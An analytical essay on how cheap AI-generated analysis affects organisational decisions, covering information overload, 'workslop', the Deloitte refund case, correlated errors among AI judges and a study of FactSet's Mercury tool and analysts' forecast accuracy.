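A decade before chatbots were common, campaigning organisations began to test their emails and petitions on supporters and track the response. *On "Trusting the Data" and the specter of AI-induced decision paralysis* draws on Karpf's 2016 book about this practice. Karpf favoured the testing, but he worried that leaders would use data to avoid making any decision at all. When people told him that they trusted the data, it often meant that their organisation was automatically picking whichever tactic improved its metrics, without asking whether that tactic built any real power.

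The leaders of an organisation like this have stopped choosing an aim, but the organisation is still active and may send out more emails than ever. Karpf argues that nobody can tell whether an action was strategic without knowing its goal. He thinks the danger is greater with AI, because companies promote it as able to make the choices itself.

Writing soon after the 2024 Nobel prizes, Karpf dismissed predictive AI as a rebranding of earlier hype about big data. Systems have improved a lot since then, but his argument about leadership doesn't depend on their being bad. The more accurate a system is, the more tempting it is to use the measure it is built around in place of an aim that nobody has agreed on.

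Ackoff had seen managers similarly defer to a far simpler computer system because they felt unqualified to question it. A division of one company had spent about $2 million on a computerised stock-control system and wanted to replace it with one several times as expensive. He asked a few simple questions, which the managers could have asked themselves, and found that the program was confusing the maximum stock level with the reorder level. It was costing the company almost $150,000 a month more than the manual system it had replaced.

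*Analytical Abundance: Why AI makes strategy harder* (2026), by Marc Baaij of Rotterdam School of Management, is about decisions that people know they have to make. According to Hill's summary, greater analytical capacity can keep several credible futures under consideration, so the hard part of strategy becomes choosing and committing rather than finding insights.

The coffee machine example shows how this could happen without anyone making a mistake. With the payoffs above, the firm should launch if the chance of strong demand is higher than about 44%. Suppose an AI system produces three careful scenarios that put the chance at 30%, 50% and 65%. The finance director can use the first to defend waiting, and the sales director can use either of the others to defend launching. A fourth scenario at 40% would give them more to discuss without resolving the disagreement. To end the argument,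 they need evidence that rules out some of the scenarios, or someone with the authority to choose a probability and take responsibility for it.

When analysis was expensive, a team could often afford only one scenario, and choosing that scenario more or less settled the decision. This was quick, but it hid the uncertainty. So having several credible scenarios may leave people better informed and still make it harder for them to commit.

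### Will cheaper analysis mean more of it?

These motives would matter less if organisations used AI only to produce the same number of reports for less money. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines could increase the use of coal, because they made steam worth using for more things. Economists call this a rebound effect. Hill asks whether the same will happen with machine evaluation, such as automatic scoring and ranking. His article was inspired by Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed for cheap, fast decisions inside software and named after Jevons.

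Hill hypothesises that organisations will use more evaluation in total if its cost and delay fall far enough, if they have plenty of unmet demand for it, and if other costs don't outweigh the saving. A firm that used to check one transaction in ten might check all of them. It might assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, check drafts as well as final versions, or have one system check another's results.

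He is equally clear about when this won't happen. Use may barely rise if:

- the organisation has little unmet demand, or extra checks add little;
- the work of fitting the tool in and reviewing its results costs more than running it;
- laws or professional rules limit automation;
- people don't have enough confidence in the tool.

The rebound could also be partial, with routine checks becoming abundant while evaluation of important or unusual cases stays scarce. Hill presents all of this as something for researchers to test. His only figures on Jev's price and speed come from its vendor, and he doesn't treat them as independent evidence.

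Even a large rebound needn't mean more work for people. Suppose a firm's staff check 1,000 of its 10,000 transactions, and software then takes over, checking all 10,000 and referring the doubtful ones to staff. If it refers 5%, staff have 500 to check, half as many as before. If it refers 15%, they have 1,500. Hill makes the same point without the figures, and says that whether people's work rises or falls depends on how many cases the software handles, how many exceptions it finds and how much work each one takes.

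The older research is relevant to Hill's condition about unmet demand. Someone who wants a report to answer a question needs no more reports once she knows the answer. Someone who wants protection, or the appearance of diligence, may never have enough, because a rival could always have one more. If Feldman and March were right about how common those motives are, the rebound should be strongest for the analysis that helps decisions least. Hill doesn't make this prediction, which comes from their argument.

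### Does analysis actually delay decisions?

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a study of eight microcomputer firms, found that executives who decided quickly used more information and considered more alternatives than those who decided slowly.

The fast teams followed up-to-date figures on their own operations and their competitors, while the slow teams relied more on plans and forecasts. The fast teams also compared several options side by side instead of working through them one at a time. When they disagreed, they tried to reach a consensus, and if they couldn't, the chief executive and the manager most closely concerned made the choice. The slow teams tended to wait until they reached a consensus or a deadline forced them to decide.

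The faster firms also performed better. The study covered only eight firms, all in one fast-moving industry in the 1980s, so we can't tell whether speed caused the success or good managers produced both. Even so, it is a serious problem for the simple claim that more analysis means slower decisions. It fits better with a narrower claim, that analysis slows people down when they have no agreed way to end it. The study doesn't show what would happen with AI-written scenarios, which have more in common with the slow teams' forecasts than with the fast teams' weekly figures.

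*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports an experiment with 348 participants on how access to a large language model and a time limit each affected the way people think through a strategic problem. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They measured the breadth of each person's picture of the problem (roughly how many considerations it included), its depth (how far the person worked them through), and the person's strategic foresight (the ability to predict which course of action will turn out better).

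*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to the journal issue that carried the experiment, reports that the time limit narrowed people's pictures of the problem without changing their depth, while the language model made them broader and shallower. Neither improved foresight. Using the model also increased information overload and, according to the introduction, may weaken people's sense that the resulting strategy is their own.

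Critics of cheap analysis would predict this pattern of more considerations, less thought about each and no better forecasts. But the experimenters set the time limit, so the result can't show whether people with AI would have chosen to take longer. The limit didn't improve foresight either, so the result gives little support to the hope that a fixed decision date will improve thinking as well as end delay. The journal received the paper in May 2025, so the participants probably used a model much weaker than those available in late 2026. A better model might produce more useful considerations, but it wouldn't give people more time to think about them.

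Consultants and the trade press disagree about whether AI helps executives decide. Korn Ferry, the consultancy that described executives meeting twice without choosing a pilot project, blames an abundance of options and calls commitment the scarcest resource. The consultant who writes JumpLeap, a newsletter on corporate strategy, says that across more than sixty engagements AI helped executives pull together what their firm already knew, but he thinks it did harm when they had to pick one scenario and put numbers on it. TechRadar's *How decision makers can overcome analysis paralysis with AI* recommends AI as the cure, arguing that executives hesitate because they consult too few people and lack up-to-date data. It cites a figure that 90% of strategic plans never fully meet expectations, but plans can disappoint for many reasons besides hesitation.

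These three accounts are weak evidence. Consultants choose which clients to mention, and they often sell a remedy for the problem they describe. None of the accounts compares similar firms with and without AI.

A direct test would compare how long similar decisions took before and after a firm adopted generative AI, and how many its managers postponed or dropped. It would also need a comparison group of similar firms that hadn't adopted it, because a bad year for the economy also delays decisions. The experiment by Kanis and colleagues isn't such a test, and neither is Eisenhardt's study, which covered firms that had no such tools. Even Hill's proposed research programme on cheap evaluation would measure only the number of cases evaluated, the number of criteria applied and the frequency of checks, not the time until someone decides. The case that AI delays decisions therefore still rests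 on inferences from people's motives, for which the evidence seems stronger than for the delay itself.

### When a report that changes nothing is still worth having

A report can be useful without changing the choice, even though such reports have counted as waste so far, because other people have to carry the choice out. Gans separates the value a strategy creates through better decisions from the value it creates by helping people coordinate. According to an article from Rotman School of Management, people won't carry out a strategy effectively if they don't support it.

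In the earlier example, launching is worth 64 to the manager after one favourable report, but it might be worth only 40 if the finance director thinks it's reckless and gives it half-hearted support. A second report that persuaded him to back it fully would add 24 without changing her decision. Even with only a 50% chance of persuading him, the report would be worth 12 on average, more than the 8 it takes to read and check. The value-of-information formula gives this report a value of zero because it leaves out the report's effect on anyone but the person choosing.

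AI-written analysis may be less persuasive than a colleague's. According to the Rotman article, human strategists share a language and culture with the people they need to persuade, and can use stories and empathy. An AI system has to rely on logical arguments from data. These can be compelling where results are easy to measure and verify, but less so where success depends on relationships and experience.

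Analysis can also give people something to argue with. If the manager sets out her reasons for the launch, the finance director can point to the one that is wrong, whereas if she just says she has a good feeling about it, he can only agree or disagree. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports the sociologist James Evans's argument that AI will only do strategy effectively if it helps to expose productive disagreement within an organisation. He wants it to amplify differences of view instead of replacing them with a single recommendation. Eisenhardt's fast teams suggest that this only works if somebody has the right to end the argument.

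An analysis is easier to contest when it states its reasons. Jemielniak observes in *The Optimization Trap* that people respond to an argument with a counter-argument, whereas a score feels like a fact. A hiring system that gives a candidate 73 out of 100 looks rigorous even if someone set the pass mark arbitrarily, and a rejected candidate has no stated reason to dispute. So the defence that extra analysis gives people something to contest works for a memo that lays out its assumptions, but hardly at all for a bare ranking.

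Finally, a report leaves a record. Ackoff wanted organisations to log every decision with its predicted outcome and compare the prediction with what happened, so that managers could learn from their mistakes. A record of what the manager knew at the time could also protect her if a sensible launch failed through bad luck, so she would have less reason to order a second report for cover.

One habit listed in Eight to Late is gathering information after a decision and keeping only what supports it. That used to take some effort, but an AI system can now write a well-argued case for almost any choice in a few minutes, including one made last week. Anyone who later relies on these reports needs to know when each was written and whether the manager had already made up her mind.

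## What does AI-written analysis cost the people who must read and check it?

A long file takes time to read and can also make the reader overconfident. Oskamp found this in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave 32 people, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about the man and estimated how likely they were to be right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%.

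In *Behavioral Problems of Adhering to a Decision Policy*, Slovic (1973) asked eight experienced horse-racing handicappers to predict races from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts they had picked from a longer list. In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) gave college football fans between 6 and 30 facts about each game and asked who would win. The results were similar.

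| Experiment | Information | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | First to fourth instalment | 26% to 28% | 33% to 53% |
| Slovic | 5 to 40 facts | About 17% throughout | About 19% to 31% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 6 to 30 facts | 64% to 66% | 69% to 79% |

The later facts in the football experiment had some value, since a statistical model with all the facts predicted better than one with only a few. The fans couldn't make much use of the extra facts and didn't allow for that when they estimated their own accuracy. These were small experiments in which people made predictions but didn't have to act on them. But a manager who is too sure of a forecast might well skip a trial in one city.

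*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in American law-school admission tests. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above a reference score, so the help made them more accurate, but they still overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Someone who can't tell how good an AI-assisted answer is won't know when to check it.

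### How much is too much?

*The Concept of Information Overload* (Eppler and Mengis, 2004) reviews research from management, accounting, marketing and information systems. That research usually describes an inverted U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point, then get worse. In the earlier launch example, each report improved the manager's choice, and the later ones were a loss only because of the time she spent reading them. On the inverted-U account, too many reports would make the choice itself worse.

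The number of pages at which the curve peaks depends on the reader's experience, the difficulty of the task, the time available and how well organised the material is. This makes the theory hard to use in advance, since nobody can tell by looking at five reports whether five is past the peak.

Findings on choice overload, a closely related effect that concerns the number of options, are mixed enough that any general claim needs care. In the best-known experiment, by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), about 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a table with 6 jams bought one, against 3% of those who stopped at a table with 24. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. More options put people off in some experiments and appealed to them in others.

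*Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) pooled 99 results to find what separated the two groups. Large sets of options did more harm when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult (because of a deadline, say), when people didn't know what they wanted, and when they had to choose rather than just browse. The manager with five reports and a noon deadline seems to meet most of these conditions, especially if her firm hasn't settled what the launch is for. A colleague with clear aims and plenty of time might find all five useful. Most of these experiments were about consumer goods, so applying them to business reports is a guess, though a better one than assuming that more reading always hurts.

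### Why polish no longer helps a reader choose

Readers have always coped with large volumes of writing partly by discarding weak work unread. They could do this because, as Fahn and Li noted, length and polish were rough signs of effort. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains the theory behind this, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A signal is informative if strong and weak candidates need different amounts of knowledge and effort to produce it. Generative AI makes many of these signals easy for everyone to produce.

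Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all reports are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones look polished but only 30% of the careless ones do. A manager who reads only polished reports reads 60% of the total, and three-quarters of those are careful. Now suppose AI polishes 95% of both kinds. If she still reads every polished report, she reads 95% of the total, and only half of those are careful. The underlying work is no worse than before, but she has lost her easiest way of sorting it.

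Researchers have the same problem with one another's papers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls the output of research done largely by AI agents "polished mediocrity", meaning thin findings in confident prose with clean figures and tidy references. It suggests that experienced readers can sometimes pick up stronger signals than automatic detectors can. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) likewise lists superficial competence first among the typical properties of AI slop, ahead of the little effort it takes and its suitability for mass production.

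*The Fabricated Front* (2026), on how workers use generative AI, notes that a colleague can still notice when a message doesn't sound like its sender, and a client can still ask whether a designer really made an image. These checks probably help less with business analysis, since a pricing study in the house style shows little of its writer's voice even when a person writes it.

In *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, the software company Atlassian reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to read one of three versions of a colleague's proposal. The proposal had deliberate flaws, such as measuring success by website traffic instead of by the fall in requests to the IT department. Compared with reviewers of the rough version, reviewers of the AI-polished version were 22% less likely to flag one flaw and 15% less likely to flag another. They also took 62% more time and were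 18% less willing to give feedback. The third group read the polished version with an "early draft" label, which Atlassian offers as a quick fix.

Atlassian, which sells tools for sharing documents at work, did this research itself. The percentages are relative, so they don't show how many reviewers missed each flaw. But the design is closer to the right test than most, because the groups read the same proposal and only its presentation differed. If the result holds up, polish takes away one way readers sort good work from bad and also leads them to find fewer of the flaws in what they read.

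### Who does the work the writer skipped?

Fahn and Li's "evaluation tax" falls on whoever receives the document. In a September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Kate Niederhoffer and five co-authors popularised the word "workslop" for the worst cases. They write that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and that the receiver has to interpret, correct or redo the work.

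In a survey of 1,150 American desk workers by the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp, about 40% said they had received AI-generated "workslop" in the previous month. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes BetterUp as a leadership coaching platform. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* reports that each incident took almost two hours to fix, and that the researchers valued the lost time at up to $186 per employee per month. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents thought 15.4% of all the work content they received was workslop. About 40% of the workslop came from colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from staff to managers.

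The $186 figure appears to be the monthly loss for each person who receives workslop, so the average across the whole workforce would be about $76. Fortune (2025) reports a total loss of more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff. If all 10,000 lost $186 a month, the total would be over $22 million a year. Multiplying that by the 41% of workers affected gives about $9 million.

Even the corrected figure is a rough estimate. Respondents had to remember how long they spent on each incident, and judge for themselves whether AI had written the document and whether it was bad. People also sent useless memos before 2022, but the survey doesn't compare the two periods. It also leaves out any time the senders saved.

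*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) attributes the problem to management rather than the technology. Robichaux is chief executive of BetterUp, which sells coaching for managers, so the company also has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but independent confirmation would be useful.

The other surveys also come mostly from vendors. O'Bannon (2026), in *Are Managers and Supervisors Guilty of AI 'Workslop' Too?*, reports that more than half of American workers have received workslop from a manager. But the survey, by the résumé company Zety, covered only people who had already received workslop, so the share among all workers must be lower unless everyone has received it. A newsletter post, *The Work You Can Stand Behind*, cites a June 2026 survey by Glean, which sells workplace AI tools, in which workers saved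 11 hours a week with AI but spent 6.4 of them repairing its output. If those figures are right, repairs take up most of the time saved but still leave a net saving of 4.6 hours a week.

Whether AI saves an organisation time depends partly on how many people read each document. Suppose AI saves the writer three hours on a report, but each reader spends an extra half-hour working out what it means and whether it is right. With two readers, the organisation saves two hours. With six it breaks even, and with ten it loses two hours, even though the writer still saves three.

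*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to the people who had to verify claims, cut through needless length, or redo something they could have asked an AI for themselves. One of them called it "bad professional practice and quite disrespectful" when a colleague spends less effort creating something than she spends understanding it. Another 76 people took stock phrases and formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text. That inference may be unfair to senders who checked the facts but left the style alone.

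Workslop also makes some recipients think less of the sender. In the BetterUp survey, 42% said they would see the colleague as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. A reader who stops trusting a colleague has to check all of that colleague's work, including the good work. The loss of trust could eventually do some good if senders care about their reputations and start checking their work before they send it.

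Errors that nobody catches can also spread. Herrera (2026), in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, reports a worry about "knowledge decay", in which poor AI output degrades the information a firm uses to make decisions. For example, an invented market-share figure in this month's memo might reappear in next year's plan, where readers would take it for an established fact and have no particular reason to check it.

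### Does it help to say that AI was involved?

When readers can't see how much care went into a report, the sender can tell them, but people seem to trust him less if he says he used AI. *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and investment funds. A follow-up, Schilke (2026), traces this loss of trust to the impressions that the person works in a less typical way, is less committed and is less authentic.

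The experiments measured trust in the person who disclosed using AI, not the quality of his report or whether its figures were right. An analyst who checked everything the AI produced and disclosed using it could be trusted less than one who checked nothing and kept quiet. If analysts learn this, the careful ones will stop disclosing too, and readers will know less than before about which reports used AI.

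A general warning that a document is AI-generated still leaves the reader to check it. One respondent in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* complained about colleagues who forward confidently worded drafts without warning that nobody has checked the specifics. Another hated getting documents marked as AI-generated with a request to verify them, because the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME". Both respondents wanted the sender to do the checking.

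A note on what the sender has checked would be more useful. The pricing study's author could write that he traced every price to a retailer's website last Tuesday but took the market-size figure from the AI system without checking it. The manager would then know where to spend her twenty minutes. *The Fabricated Front* similarly argues that company policy should specify the human participation a task requires, because asking only whether someone used AI does little. The manager would still have to trust the note, but it is specific enough for her to test one item.

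### The report that Deloitte had to refund

The best-known failure of checking so far is a report Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In 2025 the department paid about A$440,000 for a review of its system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. As Fahn and Li recount, the 237-page report contained apparent AI-generated errors, including citations to papers that don't exist and a misattributed legal quotation. That October, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. It disclosed in the corrected version that the team had used an OpenAI GPT-4o model. The department maintained that the recommendations stood.

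Neither Deloitte nor the department found the errors before publication. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, found them afterwards. He told the Associated Press that he first noticed a book attributed to a law professor at his own university. He knew at once that something was wrong, because he had never heard of the book and its subject was outside her field. A reader who didn't know the literature as he did would have seen a plausible title by a real professor.

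That reader could still have caught the problem by looking up the references. Ars Technica counted 141 sources in the original reference list and 127 in the corrected one. If the 14 missing sources were the bad ones, someone who looked up 10 references at random would have had about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them, and someone who looked up 20 about a 90% chance. Looking up 20 references would take perhaps an afternoon, and the contract was worth A$440,000.

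Fahn and Li offer a plausible explanation for why people skip checking. Organisations reward visible output, such as documents and slides, while checking is slow and mostly invisible, and nothing happens when it goes well. Fahn develops the argument in an April 2026 University of Hong Kong working paper. In his model, AI makes all work easier, but it reduces the effort needed for satisfactory work most. Doing just enough therefore becomes more tempting, even for someone who could now do excellent work with less effort than before.

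Who does the checking also matters. Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026) argues that a reviewer has to understand the work well enough to challenge it, so firms can't pass checking down to junior staff or treat it as a routine approval. A reviewer rewarded for speed will approve whatever arrives. Rudge's experience fits this argument. But the lab carries Deloitte's name, and Deloitte sells experienced people's time, so it stands to gain from the view that only experienced people can check. Some checks also need little experience, since a junior employee with a library login could have found the missing books.

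The errors in this case were also easy to detect, since anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. A wrong conclusion drawn from real papers would pass the same check and might never make the news. So the case can't show how often checking fails, and consultants also made mistakes before they had AI.

### Can AI do the checking?

If people are too slow to check everything, AI could do the checking. This already works well where somebody can state exactly what counts as correct. Fahn and Li give the example of Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician can write a proof so that a computer verifies every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what she intended, but she doesn't have to follow the proof.

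Software can check parts of an ordinary business report. It can confirm that a column adds up, that a quotation appears in the document cited, or that a reference exists, and this last check would have exposed the invented papers in Deloitte's report. Programmers similarly write tests that new code has to pass. But nobody can write a test in advance for whether a pricing study has compared the right products, so organisations that want to automate that check have to ask an AI system for its opinion. Automating it is attractive because AI assessment is cheaper, faster and more consistent than a person's, as Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) note in *When an AI Judges Your Work*.

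One AI judge can be wrong, so people often ask several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this helps. He gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one chosen by most of 100 human readers.

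The benefit of a vote depends on how far the judges make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

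Kohli calculates that if the nine AI judges had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Using judges from different companies helped very little, and the two most closely matched judges came from Anthropic and Google. The models' errors became more alike when Kohli had them reason step by step before answering.

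Most of the models in that test are now old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers in 400 comparisons. They were much more accurate than the models in the earlier test, averaging about 92%, but their errors were also more alike. The correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

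A checker that is right 92% of the time is still very useful, but the manager shouldn't treat the second and third opinions as strong confirmation of the first. On another set of comparisons, about the safety of chatbots' answers, the same three judges averaged 71%, and their majority vote did slightly worse, at 68%.

Shared errors can also mislead someone who does the statistics. If a firm compares two AI tools on 100 tasks and has ten judges vote on each, it gets 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their simulated comparisons, one side was significantly better when the test treated every vote as independent, but not when it counted each task once.

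Adding different judges helped somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller, weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.83 independent votes, up from 1.88. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six alone, but it was still less accurate than the three top judges. The researchers don't know why leading models share so many errors.

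Both experiments used short questions with fixed answers. Checking a twenty-page report requires noticing what is missing as well as choosing between two options, and different models might make the same errors more or less often on that task than they did in the experiments. Kohli points out that where human readers disagreed, the majority's choice may have reflected a preference rather than a fact.

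AI judges could still help people decide what to check. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of them. They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. A firm that sent only the disputed pairs to people could therefore catch up to nine-tenths of the errors. But people would have to check about two-thirds of the pairs, and the firm would miss the roughly 29 errors on which all the judges agreed.

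That calculation assumes people check the cases they get as carefully as they would without the machines. But Fahn and Li cite evidence that reviewers put in less effort once an algorithm has made a first pass. Suppose the manager alone catches 80% of the errors in a report and an AI checker alone catches 70%. If the errors they miss are unrelated and she stays careful, only 6% get past both. If she relaxes because the system has already checked, and catches only 30% of what it missed, 21% get through, slightly more than the 20% she would have missed by checking the report alone.

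## What happened when financial analysts got AI research tools?

Stock analysts write the kind of report that AI makes cheaper, and their forecasts can be checked in a way that a firm's internal memos hardly ever are. An analyst at a brokerage typically follows about twenty companies, writes reports on them for investors, and forecasts each company's earnings per share (its profit divided by its number of shares). Anyone can compare the forecast with the earnings the company later announces. Several analysts usually forecast the same company's earnings, so researchers can also compare analysts who faced much the same uncertainty.

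An accurate earnings forecast doesn't show that anybody invested well, because a forecast is a prediction, not a decision. But to make a forecast, an analyst has to weigh a lot of evidence and publicly commit to one figure, which is part of what the manager with five reports has to do.

### FactSet adds an AI system

FactSet sells financial data to brokerages and investors. On 14 December 2023 it launched Mercury, an AI system that uses FactSet's own databases to answer questions asked in ordinary English. For example, an analyst could ask which companies had rising debt and have Mercury draw the charts. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) used the launch to study what happens when analysis suddenly takes professionals less work.

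The researchers collected 162,862 reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They dropped most of them, mainly because the reports contained no new forecast or didn't match a record in the standard forecast database. That left 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read each report and listed its sources, topics and methods. Two students checked 198 extracts, and at least one objected to about 3% of the sources, 11% of the topics and 9% of the methods.

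The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet as a source with reports that didn't, before and after the launch:

effect = (change in reports citing FactSet) − (change in other reports)

If 2024 was harder to forecast, both groups should have got worse, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that shared effect. Xue and colleagues also adjusted for the date, the analyst, the company in each year and the brokerage in each year.

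| Measure | Estimated effect | Size relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sources | about 4.9 more per report | 26% more |
| Topics | about 5.8 more per report | 24% more |
| Analytical methods | about 1.7 more per report | 21% more |
| Chance of appearing within three days of an earnings announcement | 3.3 percentage points higher | Average 29% |
| Relative forecast accuracy | 0.157 lower | Average 0.435 |
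| Extra trading in the company's shares around the report | 0.127 percentage points lower | 21% less |

The reports contained more and came out slightly sooner, but the forecasts in them got worse relative to other analysts' forecasts.

The accuracy score is how far an analyst's error falls below the median error of all analysts who forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, measured in standard deviations of the group's errors. If the median error is 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 4 cents, an analyst who misses by 6 cents scores (10 − 6) / 4 = 1. A fall of 0.157 in her score would mean that she misses by about 6.6 cents instead.

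The fall is small for any one forecast, at about a tenth of the scores' standard deviation of about 1.5. But it is more than a third of the average score of 0.435, which is above zero partly because a new forecast can use news that the older ones missed.

The accuracy result held up in most of the researchers' checks, but ranged from 0.074 to 0.201 when they reweighted the reports, adjusted for conditions month by month, or defined FactSet users by analyst or brokerage instead of by report. The evidence was weak by the usual statistical standards when they defined users by brokerage or allowed for each analyst's usual accuracy on each company. The results on speed and trading were more fragile, and both disappeared with the month-by-month adjustment.

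The extra content appeared in the first quarter of 2024, right after the launch, but accuracy didn't clearly fall until the second quarter. Accuracy was still down in October, when the data end, so the drop doesn't seem to be a brief problem while people learned to use the system.

### Too little attention or worse information?

Mercury could have made forecasts worse by giving analysts bad information, or by giving them more good information than they had time to weigh. To tell these explanations apart, Xue and colleagues first looked at which analysts' forecasts had become less accurate.

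| Comparison | Effect on accuracy, stretched analysts | Effect on accuracy, other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Many companies to follow, or few | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Small team, or large | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Revised forecasts for several companies that day, or just one | −0.205 | −0.066 |

In each row, accuracy fell clearly among the analysts with less attention to spare. For the others, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Information overload would produce this pattern, since an analyst who has to update three companies the same day has little time to use five extra sources on each.

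The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction but make one easier to find. Even so, only the first row passed the conventional 5% threshold. The three rows also overlap, because an analyst who follows many companies is more likely to revise several forecasts in a day.

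FactSet reports as a whole contained about a quarter more material, but no group of analysts clearly became more accurate, not even those with few companies to follow. Similarly, extra facts did not clearly improve the accuracy of the football fans and horse-racing handicappers in the earlier experiments.

For the second test, Xue and colleagues used a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Its inputs were 66 measures for each forecast. Most were counts of the favourable, neutral and unfavourable items in the analyst's report, and the rest included the company's recent finances and the average of other analysts' forecasts. The researchers trained the program on 70% of the data, tested it on the remaining 30%, and repeated this with 100 different random splits.

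The program's forecasts were somewhat better than the analysts' on average. In the same test samples, the analysts' accuracy fell by 0.100 for FactSet reports after the launch, while the program's rose by 0.018, which is indistinguishable from no change. The program's accuracy also didn't fall on the reports from overstretched analysts.

If Mercury had filled the reports with misleading evidence, a program that relied on that evidence should have got worse too, but the program's performance held steady. This suggests that the evidence was still good and that people struggled to use it, since the program can process 66 measures as easily as six and doesn't get tired.

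This is a clever test, but the program also had the company's past earnings and other analysts' forecasts. It may have relied mostly on these, in which case it could have forecast well even if the new material in the reports was poor. Because that material came from finished reports, it also excluded anything the analyst read in Mercury but left out. Finally, the random splits let the program train on data from 2024 before "predicting" 2022, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge may have helped it.

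A separate check partly fills the gap. The researchers tested whether the favourable and unfavourable items in a report still predicted changes in the company's earnings. They found no significant decline in this predictive power for FactSet reports after the launch, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one.

Other explanations had less support. Reports didn't become more repetitive or harder to read, as they might have if analysts had padded them with AI-written text. Accuracy fell no more in reports published within three days of an announcement than in other reports, which makes it less likely that rushing caused the decline.

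The attention explanation looks weak where it relies on conflicting evidence. Xue and colleagues found that FactSet reports contained more conflicting evidence after the launch, and that reports with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. But multiplying the two estimates gives a fall in accuracy of only about 0.004, out of a total fall of 0.157, so the conflict they measured can't explain much of the loss. The amount of material might explain more, or there may be conflicts that a count of favourable and unfavourable items misses.

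Limited attention is still the best explanation on this evidence. It explains both the pattern among busy analysts and the machine's steady performance, while bad information doesn't easily explain either.

### Did the analysts actually use Mercury?

The researchers had no record of which analysts used Mercury, FactSet's AI system. They could see only whether a report cited FactSet, and an analyst could get a share price from FactSet without using Mercury. Some analysts who didn't cite FactSet were probably using ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues argue that misclassifying analysts in either direction would make the measured effects too small, which is true if the errors are unrelated to the analysts' accuracy.

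In a test on about 1,000 reports, the AI detector GPTZero flagged more of the FactSet reports after the launch, but the evidence was statistically weak. One other measure of machine-like writing also gave weak evidence of AI writing, and another showed no change. These results don't rule out that analysts used Mercury, since an analyst can use it to find data and make charts and still write every sentence herself.

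FactSet's own figures leave some doubt about how many people had the new tools. By the end of its 2024 financial year, its preview programme for AI products had just over 50 clients across banking, investment and wealth management. Xue and colleagues present this as evidence of adoption, and it may be, but the number seems small for a product that is supposed to have changed reports across the industry within weeks. It also doesn't show how many of the 21 brokerages were among the clients.

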